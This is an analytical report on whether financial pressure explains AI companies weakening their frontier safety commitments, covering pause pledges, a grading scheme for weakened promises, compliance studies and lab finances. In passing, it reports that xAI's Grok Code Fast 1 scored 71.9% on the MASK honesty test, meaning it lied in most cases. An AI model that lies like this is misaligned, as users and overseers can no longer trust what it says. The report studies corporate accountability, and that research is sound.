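# Financial pressure and the durability of AI labs' safety commitments

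## What AI labs have promised and why money might matter

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to do, or not do, something to reduce harm from its models. The companies that build the most capable models have made many of these promises since 2023. Most are voluntary. The company writes the text, judges whether it has complied, and can usually rewrite the text later, as several companies have done. In the best-known case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher describes this February 2026 change in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks corporate AI safety policies.

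Regulators, customers and investors all plan around these promises, so it matters whether anyone can predict which ones will last. Financial pressure is the obvious explanation for why companies change them. If it is correct, a company's accounts and market position should help predict the changes. The main alternative explanation is that the companies wrote their first promises before anyone knew how to test for dangerous capabilities, and have been correcting their mistakes since.

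### Who builds the models, and who pays

OpenAI still depends on private investors. It was valued at $852 billion when it took the first formal step towards an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). The listing has since slipped to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now trying to raise up to $20 billion, down from the $30 billion it wanted in September, after investors showed less interest than it expected and some cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks.

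Other labs are part of rich parent companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each build models in-house. Revenue from advertising, cloud computing and retail funds these labs, so they do not have to raise money from outside investors every year. Their parent companies are publicly traded, but AI is one of several businesses they run.

Two leading AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI and its Grok models, listed in June, and Anthropic listed on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of its share offering and a simultaneous private sale at about $119.5 billion. The private buyers included Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, each of which competes with Anthropic, supplies it, or does both. Such ties are common. SpaceX, for example, leases computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Axios' *AI arms race approaches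 IPO reckoning* (2026) attributed the rush to public markets to a race that had become too expensive and competitive for even the best-funded private companies.

### What a frontier safety framework is

AI labs have made many of their safety promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023.

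These commitments follow an "if-then" logic. A company picks a harm it wants to prevent, such as an amateur building a biological weapon, and describes the capability that would make a model dangerous in that way. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, one such threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The company tests its models against the threshold, typically before release and sometimes during training. If a model crosses it, the company must add stronger measures to block misuse and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. If these safeguards are not ready, many frameworks call for a halt.

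Labs' safety frameworks differ in when they require safeguards. OpenAI requires them before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. The rule for "Critical" models affects much more of the company's business because it applies even before a model is released.

These promises spread quickly. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary pledges on testing and security. Anthropic published its framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published frameworks in December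 2025. Six of the twenty signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu and MiniMax, had still not published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Some of these promises are now legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on companies that sign it. But as Gallagher points out, these rules leave the substance of the framework largely to the company, so a company that writes a weak framework has only weak legal duties under it.

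### The main kinds of promise

The promises differ in how much they cost a company and when it has to pay, which matters a good deal for whether we can use its finances to predict if it will keep them.

A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not ready. In its framework, Meta promises that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Such a pledge costs a company almost nothing until it applies, when the company may lose its most valuable product.

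Keeping promises about testing and disclosure costs a little money with every release. Google, for example, promised new evaluations whenever a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an upgrade to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked Google about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first pointed to the older model's evaluations, then added that Google had carried out further safety checks.

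Security standards are a steadier expense. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's review include measures to stop outsiders from stealing model weights. OpenAI's framework calls for security controls while a High-capability model is still in development. Customers rarely notice this work, and it brings in little revenue by itself.

A lab that restricts how its models are used loses customers who want the prohibited uses. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk, and Anthropic has been challenging that in court.

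Finally, companies promise resources for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Keeping that promise would tie up scarce chips that could otherwise serve paying users or train the next product.

### Three ways money could undo a promise

The simplest mechanism is a shortage of cash. A company's cash burn is what it spends beyond what it takes in, and its runway is how long its cash will last at that rate without new funding. When the runway gets short, managers look for cuts that will not reduce next month's sales, and safety research and security fit that description well. This can happen without anyone rejecting safety. If a safety team and a product group want the same chips, the product group can point to revenue. Pressure may also come from outside, since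 a lab that needs another funding round has to please potential investors. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and computing suppliers will not tolerate safety commitments that impede returns, whatever a lab's founders wanted.

Commercial success can threaten a safety commitment as much as a cash shortage can. The cost of delay is the revenue or market position a company loses by holding a model back, and it rises when sales are booming or a rival is close behind. A month's pause costs little for a company with few customers but a great deal for one whose customers can quickly switch to a competitor's model. Financial slack, meaning resources beyond what a company needs to meet its obligations and keep operating, helps with a cash shortage but does much less to offset the cost of delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close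 reading of the company's prospectus, noted that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Such a company can afford a pause this quarter, but its plans depend on continued growth.

Two people at Anthropic have described this mechanism directly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both men had reasons to present the policy change sympathetically, and competition is a more flattering reason than greed. Still, they were describing pressure on their own company,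 and neither said it was running out of money.

Some companies prepare for this problem by writing a competitor clause into their policies. The clause lets a company lower its safeguards, without changing its policy, if rivals do not match them.

Listed companies face a quarterly deadline because they report results every three months and analysts publish forecasts of those results. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue of $7.56 billion beat the $6.47 billion analysts expected, but that Starlink, its satellite internet service, added fewer subscribers than expected. A delayed model launch could lead to a similar shortfall within weeks. Managers who want to avoid one may release a model in the last month of a quarter when they would otherwise have waited.

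It is unclear how strongly this applies to Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the listing as a test of the company's founding commitment. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust of financially disinterested people can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders cannot easily force a change of policy, but they can sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who own stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's legal form.

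### The case that companies are learning

None of this shows that money caused any particular change. In 2023 nobody had operated a frontier safety framework, so the labs had to guess which capabilities would matter, how to measure them and which safeguards would work. Some guesses were bound to be wrong, and keeping a bad rule merely to look consistent would not make anyone safer. All twelve frameworks in METR's review include provisions for revising them. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in 2026, and five of the nine date from that year. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence of whether a company is backing away from its promises.

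OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, shows why the learning view is worth considering but hard to check. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity, which appeared to trigger safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. If that is right, the company had found a real flaw in its rule, though it did so when the rule stood in the way of a product launch. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

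Karnofsky's account also involves both learning and financial pressure. A rule that rewards a company for finding its own models harmless is badly designed, which is a good reason to replace it. But the reward exists only because a pause would hurt the company's business. A company may discover a real defect in a promise mainly because the promise has become expensive.

### What each explanation predicts

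The explanations make different predictions about which promises should weaken, where and when. A weakening here means any change in a commitment's text, or in how a company applies it, that lets the company do something it had promised not to do or skip something it had promised to do.

| Explanation | Promises most at risk | When they should weaken | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash | Safety research, security, costly testing | When runway is short or a funding round disappoints | Investor-backed labs; rarely divisions of rich parents |
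| Cost of delay | Pause pledges, testing before release | Near a major launch, or after a rival pulls close | Any leading lab, including rich ones |
| Earnings targets | Promises that postpone revenue or turn customers away | After a listing or shortly before one, and late in a quarter | Listed companies and those about to list |
| Learning | Rules that have proved unworkable, cheap or expensive | After new research, test results or an incident | All labs, whatever their finances |

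The direction of change is also informative. If companies are mainly learning, they should sometimes discover that an old rule was too lax and tighten it, even when doing so seriously disadvantages them, and they should replace any rule they remove with something that serves the same purpose. Learning alone would not easily explain a long run of changes that all make it easier to release models.

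The timing of a change to a safety rule is limited evidence that money caused it. A rule about dangerous capabilities first constrains a company when it has a model that might have them. At that point the rule becomes expensive to follow and its defects become visible, so a company that changes it just before a launch could be avoiding the expense or fixing the defects. Comparisons between labs are more useful. Two companies with similar models have access to much the same research on how to test them. If only the one with little funding left or a fast-growing business loosens its rules, money becomes the better explanation.

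A stock market listing creates a different difficulty because it changes two pressures at once. Anthropic's share sale made a cash shortage less likely but exposed the company to quarterly expectations. If Anthropic maintains its research budgets after November 2026 but loosens its release rules, that would suggest the reason was earnings targets or the cost of delay. If OpenAI cuts safety research before its own listing, that would be consistent with a shortage of cash.

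Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is evidence against the simple theory that AI labs abandon every promise that costs them money. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge that month, but it kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons and accepted the loss of federal business. One could reply that the restrictions were good for sales elsewhere. Axios called the company's safety-first stance both its strongest differentiator and its biggest constraint. Even so, the simple theory would have wrongly predicted that Anthropic would drop the restrictions along with the pledge.

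## Deciding when a commitment has been abandoned

Testing these predictions requires a dated list of weakenings. Companies rarely announce that they are giving up a promise. Instead, they publish a new version of a policy, often longer than the last, that adds an exception to a duty or turns it into an aim. A list based on news coverage would also include more weakenings at the companies journalists watch most closely. A fixed procedure helps with both problems, provided assessors apply it to every company in the same way.

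### Comparing the old and new texts

The first step is to save dated copies of both texts, along with any explanation the company gave. Companies overwrite their policy pages, so it is best to save the original before it changes. Recent rules make this easier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of company safety practices. California's law and similar ones in New York and Illinois give large developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's code must keep a changelog with version numbers and dates. The Midas Project also tracks policy changes on its public dashboard, Watchtower, as Gallagher describes.

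Next, the assessor identifies exactly what the promise requires: what the company must do, for which models, what triggers the duty, when it falls due, what exceptions apply, and who decides whether the company has complied. Small differences in scope can matter a lot. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July 2023 pledges covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company whose next model would beat its own best but still trail GPT-4 therefore had duties only under the September wording.

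Some statements contain no obligation that a company could break, so they should not be listed as commitments. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each made this depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and neither defined what would trigger a pause.

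The assessor can then classify the change.

| Type of change | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Clause deleted | The old duty has no counterpart in the new text |
| Condition added | The duty now depends on something new, such as what rivals do |
| Threshold redefined | The same duty starts at a higher level of capability, or covers fewer models |
| Deadline missed | The date passes and the company has not acted |
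| Kept on paper but not performed | The wording is unchanged but the company does not follow it |
| Replaced by a goal | "We will" becomes "we aim to" |

Comparing texts will not reveal a missed deadline or a promise that a company has quietly stopped keeping. xAI's record includes an example of each. According to Gallagher, the company published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. In the framework, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Unless the framework exempted coding models, the assessor should record that the commitment remained in the text but was not followed, and include the company's explanation.

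### Grading severity

The severity of a change depends on what it newly allows the company to do. The amount of rewriting is a poor guide, since replacing "will" with "may" can remove an entire duty. The assessor grades both the old text and the new one on the scale below, which measures how much freedom a text leaves the company.

| Grade | What the company is free to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that the promise rules out |
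| 1 | Keep the promise late, or in less detail |
| 2 | Skip the promised step in narrow cases that outsiders can check |
| 3 | Skip it under a broad condition, with the company itself judging whether the condition holds |
| 4 | Do what the promise was meant to prevent, in any circumstances |

A commitment that reaches grade 4 has been abandoned, even if the company still calls it a commitment. Moving from grade 0 to grade 3 seriously weakens a commitment, but the company still has to claim that the condition holds, and outsiders can dispute that claim. The steps between grades are not equal in size, so it is better to record "0 to 3" than to subtract one grade from the other or average grades across companies.

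If a company's conduct changes but the wording of its policy does not, the assessor grades the conduct as if it were the written policy. The assessor records a single breach as an event, not a policy change. But if the company defends the breach as the correct reading of its rule, that reading is effectively its new policy.

An assessor should record new promises separately from abandoned ones. In April 2026 Meta removed its framework's instruction to stop development, but it also added loss of human control as a risk category and promised a public report with each frontier release. Those reports may tell outsiders more about a dangerous model, but they do not oblige Meta to stop developing it. A single net score would require weighing reports against pauses, and nobody has a way to do that. The assessor should also note whether each addition serves the same purpose as the rule it replaces,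 which helps to test the learning explanation.

### Promises that always had a way out

If a promise always had an escape clause that let the company set it aside on its own judgement, it started at grade 3, and deleting it later moves it only to grade 4. The company has given up less than it may appear, because it had promised less.

xAI's honesty threshold shows how much this can matter. Read alone, the threshold is a firm ban, and releasing the coding model is a move from 0 to 4. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the same framework allowed that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". With that sentence included, the ban was never firm and the starting grade is 3. xAI did not rely on the sentence when it defended the release, so an assessor should record both readings.

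A general right to revise a policy differs from an escape clause, because a company with that right still has to follow a rule until it changes that rule. METR found such provisions in every framework it reviewed, so if they counted as escape clauses, no revision would ever count as weakening a commitment.

A company that lowers its safeguards under an existing competitor clause is doing what its commitment already allowed. The company weakened the commitment when it added the clause, possibly years earlier, so that is the date to compare with its finances. The later use of the clause still deserves its own entry because it shows the clause's practical effect.

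### A worked example

Suppose a company published this rule in January 2025: "We will not release a model that reaches Level 3 for cyberattacks until an outside evaluator confirms that our safeguards work." In March 2026, it replaced the rule with this one: "We aim to obtain outside review before releasing a Level 3 model, and may proceed without it if a competitor has released a comparable model. We will publish our own safeguard tests."

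The old commitment bans the release of a Level 3 model until an outside evaluator confirms that its safeguards work. The company has kept the Level 3 threshold but added a condition about competitors and replaced the promise with a goal. The second change matters more, because a company that only aims to obtain a review may release the model without one even when no competitor has anything similar. The goal is also only a "review", so the company could release the model even if the evaluator reports that the safeguards fail.

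The change therefore counts as a move from 0 to 4, dated March 2026, even if the company has no Level 3 model yet. The company's promise to publish its own tests goes in the separate column, marked as serving a different purpose, because it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

The answer would be different if the 2025 rule had ended with "unless our chief executive judges that delay would create a greater risk". The grade would then go from 3 to 4, and the company would have dropped only the requirement that a named person make the decision and answer for it. If the company had instead kept the ban and added only the exception for competitors, the grade would go from 0 to 3, because the company would decide which models were "comparable".

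### What companies did about their White House pledges

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to check whether AI companies have done what they promised a government. It covers the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on all of them. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

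Each question also had its own criteria. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that the team had enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did. General cloud security did not count as protection for model weights, and testimony to the Senate did not count as sharing information with the government.

The average company scored 53%. Scores varied widely, and the earliest signatories generally did best.

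| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Membership helped a company earn up to two of the 30 points, which explains only a small part of the gap.

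The results by commitment were just as uneven.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
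| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for weight security differ because Palantir receives none of the three points in one part of the paper and all three in another. The same discrepancy explains why Palantir's total score appears as both 37% and 47%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security. The watermarking average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. Anthropic received all four points this way. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 84%.

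A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from finding a broken promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned a point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

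The study also covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether a company improved after signing or has since stopped doing something it once did. An assessor should label a low score "no public evidence" rather than "kept on paper but not performed" unless there is evidence that the company skipped the step.

Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. That is only modest agreement, because two people who each awarded about half the points at random would agree about half the time. The researchers were answering yes-or-no questions with written criteria. A six-way classification with a severity grade leaves more room for disagreement, so at least two people should code each change separately and record where they differ.

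### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published four editions of its index. For the latest, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. They used public documents, press reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the results across areas.

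Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The most important finding here is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause. The changes differ. Anthropic replaced a unilateral pause with a promise to delay that depends on its competitors, while OpenAI kept a halt at its highest risk level but added a competitor clause.

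Google DeepMind changed its commitment in two steps. In the first version of its framework, the company wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development". In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold, and the third version contained no such language. The first change was a move from 0 to 3 on the severity scale, and the second was a move from 3 to 4. A reader who compared only the last two versions would have seen the removal of a weak sentence, so it helps to compare each new version with the strongest earlier one as well as with the one before it.

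"Voided" is still too strong for part of that promise. The institute's own evidence shows that Google DeepMind releases a model externally only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company has dropped its pledge to pause development, but external release still depends on a condition that the company itself judges, which is grade 3.

Meta replaced the instruction to stop at its critical risk threshold with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the threshold below with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta must still reduce the risk, but its chief AI officer decides whether it has done enough, so this is also a move from 0 to 3.

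The pause finding is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the policies, whereas the grades depend on the experts' judgement. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within each area, so two experts could emphasise different parts of the same evidence. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

The publisher has an interest in the result too. The institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and evidence that voluntary promises are failing supports its case. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly and leave customers to add safety controls. The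 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* similarly judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing highly dangerous models. But the center is also worried about catastrophic risk, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a fresh comparison of the texts would be.

Comparing grades between editions is risky because the institute kept 35 indicators but added two, on safety incidents and military use, along with Mistral and a new expert. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but it did not return the survey this time, so part of its fall may reflect missing information. OpenAI's grade slipped from C+ to C on a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the report still lists it as a C+. Events can also change the scores. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that scores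 for current harms fell considerably in the previous edition, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT.

Even a perfectly consistent index would measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it has kept its promises. A company can weaken a strong promise and still rank above rivals that never made one. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, in the same edition in which one expert wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

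## Measuring the financial pressure on a lab

To test whether money explains these weakenings, an assessor needs to know the state of each company's finances when it changed its promises. "Financial pressure" can mean several things, and an assessor who picks the measure after seeing the outcome can make almost any company look desperate or comfortable. It is better to choose the measures in advance and record them for every lab-quarter (one company over three months).

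The figures should come from the end of the previous quarter. If a company drops a safety test in January and sells more as a result, its March accounts will include the extra sales.

### The measures and their formulas

| Measure | Formula | What it captures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash burn | Cash spent minus cash taken in, leaving out new funding | How fast the company is using up its money | A large prepayment can distort a single quarter |
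| Runway | Cash on hand ÷ annual cash burn | How long the company can go without investors | It assumes that spending and sales stay the same |
| Obligation cover | Cash on hand ÷ payments the company has contracted to make | How far the company depends on future sales | It can lump next month's bills with bills due in 20 years |
| Growth | This quarter's revenue ÷ last quarter's, minus 1 | Whether the business is keeping up with its plans | The rate usually falls as a company gets bigger |
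| Market share | The company's revenue ÷ all revenue in its market | Whether rivals are taking its customers | The answer depends on how the assessor defines the market |
| Time to funding | Months until a planned listing or the end of a funding round | When investors have the most influence | Plans slip |
| Cost of delay | Revenue if a model launches on time, minus revenue if it launches late | What a pause would cost | Nobody observes both outcomes |

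Cash burn is hard to find because private companies rarely publish their cash flow. Press reports usually give losses instead, and a loss can be higher or lower than the burn. Paying staff in shares adds to the loss although no money leaves the company. Buying a data centre adds more to the burn than to the loss at first, because the company pays up front but spreads the cost over many years of accounts.

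Market share has a different problem. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue. But total revenue combines consumer subscriptions with sales to businesses, and a company can lose share in one market while gaining it in the other. This distinction may matter less in future because the two companies now compete directly for the same buyers. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now provide most of the company's revenue.

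Cash burn and runway are weak measures of financial pressure on a lab owned by a rich parent company, such as Google DeepMind, but growth, market share and the cost of delay still apply.

### Financial slack

Organisation theorists use a broader concept, slack, for what a company can spare. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom needs enough in return to stay. Slack is whatever the company has beyond what it needs to keep them. It builds up in good years, as budgets grow and deadlines loosen, and the company can draw on it in bad years without losing anyone it needs.

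By this definition, a safety programme may itself be slack. If no customer, investor or employee would leave without it, the programme is one of the easiest things to cut, but if key researchers would resign over its loss, it is closer to a necessary payment, like their salaries. Whether a company keeps a safety promise may therefore depend on who would leave if it broke the promise, as well as on how much money it has.

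*On the Measurement of Organizational Slack*, a 1981 article by L. J. Bourgeois, proposed measuring a company's slack from outside by tracking changes in published figures such as retained profits, working capital and debt. Changes are more useful than levels here because $10 billion in the bank could be plenty for one lab and a few months' spending for another.

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati, in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), asked managers in 264 departments of two multinational companies how much output would suffer if their department lost a tenth of its staff time or its budget. A department that could absorb the loss easily had a lot of slack. Innovation rose with slack up to a moderate level, then fell. With too little slack, managers could not risk experiments that might fail, and with too much they stopped weeding out bad projects.

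Nohria and Gulati studied innovation, and safety commitments may not follow the same curve (research in other industries is more directly relevant to safety). Still, their result is a reason not to assume that each extra billion dollars makes a lab's safety commitments more secure. A lab with spare money can also sign bigger contracts, which reduce the amount it has left.

### OpenAI at the end of 2025

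OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, beating its internal target of $10 billion, and spent $34 billion. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing.

The more precise operating loss was $20.9 billion. OpenAI also reported a net loss of $38.5 billion, and a loss of about $8 billion once non-cash items are left out. It had roughly $25 billion in cash at the end of the year. Its runway depends heavily on which loss stands in for cash burn:

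| Loss used as annual burn | Runway on $25 billion | Runway with $122 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion, without non-cash items | 3.1 years | 18 years |
| $20.9 billion, operating loss | 1.2 years | 7 years |
| $38.5 billion, net loss | 8 months | 3.8 years |

The net loss is the least useful of the three. About $30 billion of it, or four fifths, involved no cash. Part of that was operating costs such as pay in shares. Another $17.6 billion arose outside OpenAI's operations, probably because the company's value rose. When investors hold rights that convert into shares, those rights become more valuable as the company does. Accounting rules treat that increase as a cost to the company, so a rise in its value can produce a large reported loss.

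In an even larger example, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz explains that the gap came from revaluing notes that investors could exchange for shares. A forecaster who relied on net losses would have concluded that Anthropic was in deep financial trouble just as investors were bidding up its value.

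For OpenAI, the $8 billion figure is closest to cash burn, although it may leave out spending on buildings and equipment. The operating loss, which includes share-based pay, is a useful cautious estimate because OpenAI would have to replace some of that pay with cash if its shares lost their appeal.

Early in 2026 OpenAI closed the $122 billion funding round shown in the last column. The round extended OpenAI's cash runway from between one and three years to at least seven, assuming that all the money arrived at once and spending stayed at its 2025 rate. Dina reported in August that OpenAI's losses were widening. If the operating loss doubled, the runway would fall from seven years to three and a half.

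OpenAI's behaviour is a better guide than the formula. By September it was seeking another $30 billion. A company that expected its cash to last until 2033 would have had little reason to hurry, though it might still have raised money early if investors were offering good terms.

### Anthropic's cash and its obligations

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows that the company was not burning cash. Mowshowitz found that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion. The runway formula doesn't give a meaningful result for such a company, because at that rate its cash would never run out.

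By contrast, Anthropic's $131 billion gives an obligation cover of 16% against its contractual commitments of about $800 billion. The amended filings raised both numbers but barely changed the ratio. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that on 30 September Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line, and $895.4 billion of commitments, which also gives a cover of 16%.

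Press reports from the autumn give different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, depending on what they count. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), a Reuters story based on a confidential draft, reported a total of at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud contracts, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips.

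The $895.4 billion total could be too high or too low. Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Excluding that part raises cover to 22%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total. Including those lowers cover to 14%. In either case, Anthropic must pay for most of its computing out of sales it has not yet made.

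Those sales are much less certain than the bills. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The company wrote in its prospectus that to generate the cash for its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

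Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $16.96 billion. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets larger, but the dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters, which Nolan suggests may reflect competition. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well in practical use with those of OpenAI and others.

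Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The loss is weak evidence of a cash problem, since it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The other main cause is stronger evidence of financial pressure. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

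A company pays such prices when it has run out of spare chips. So Anthropic had plenty of financial slack in the third quarter but apparently very little spare computing power. An assessor who looked only at the bank balance would miss this limit, which matters because safety researchers need computing power for their experiments.

### What a month's delay would cost Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic holds back a new model for a month because its safeguards are not ready. It loses some of the growth that the model would have brought, and perhaps some customers. Its existing models stay on sale, so it does not lose the whole of its monthly revenue, which averaged $5.65 billion in the third quarter.

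The quarterly figures give an estimate of monthly growth. If sales rise by the same amount every month, each month of the third quarter was three monthly increases above the matching month of the second, so the two quarters differ by nine increases. The difference was $5.4 billion, which makes each increase about $0.6 billion. If a delay pushes growth back by one month and the company does not catch up, its revenue is about $0.6 billion lower in every month that follows.

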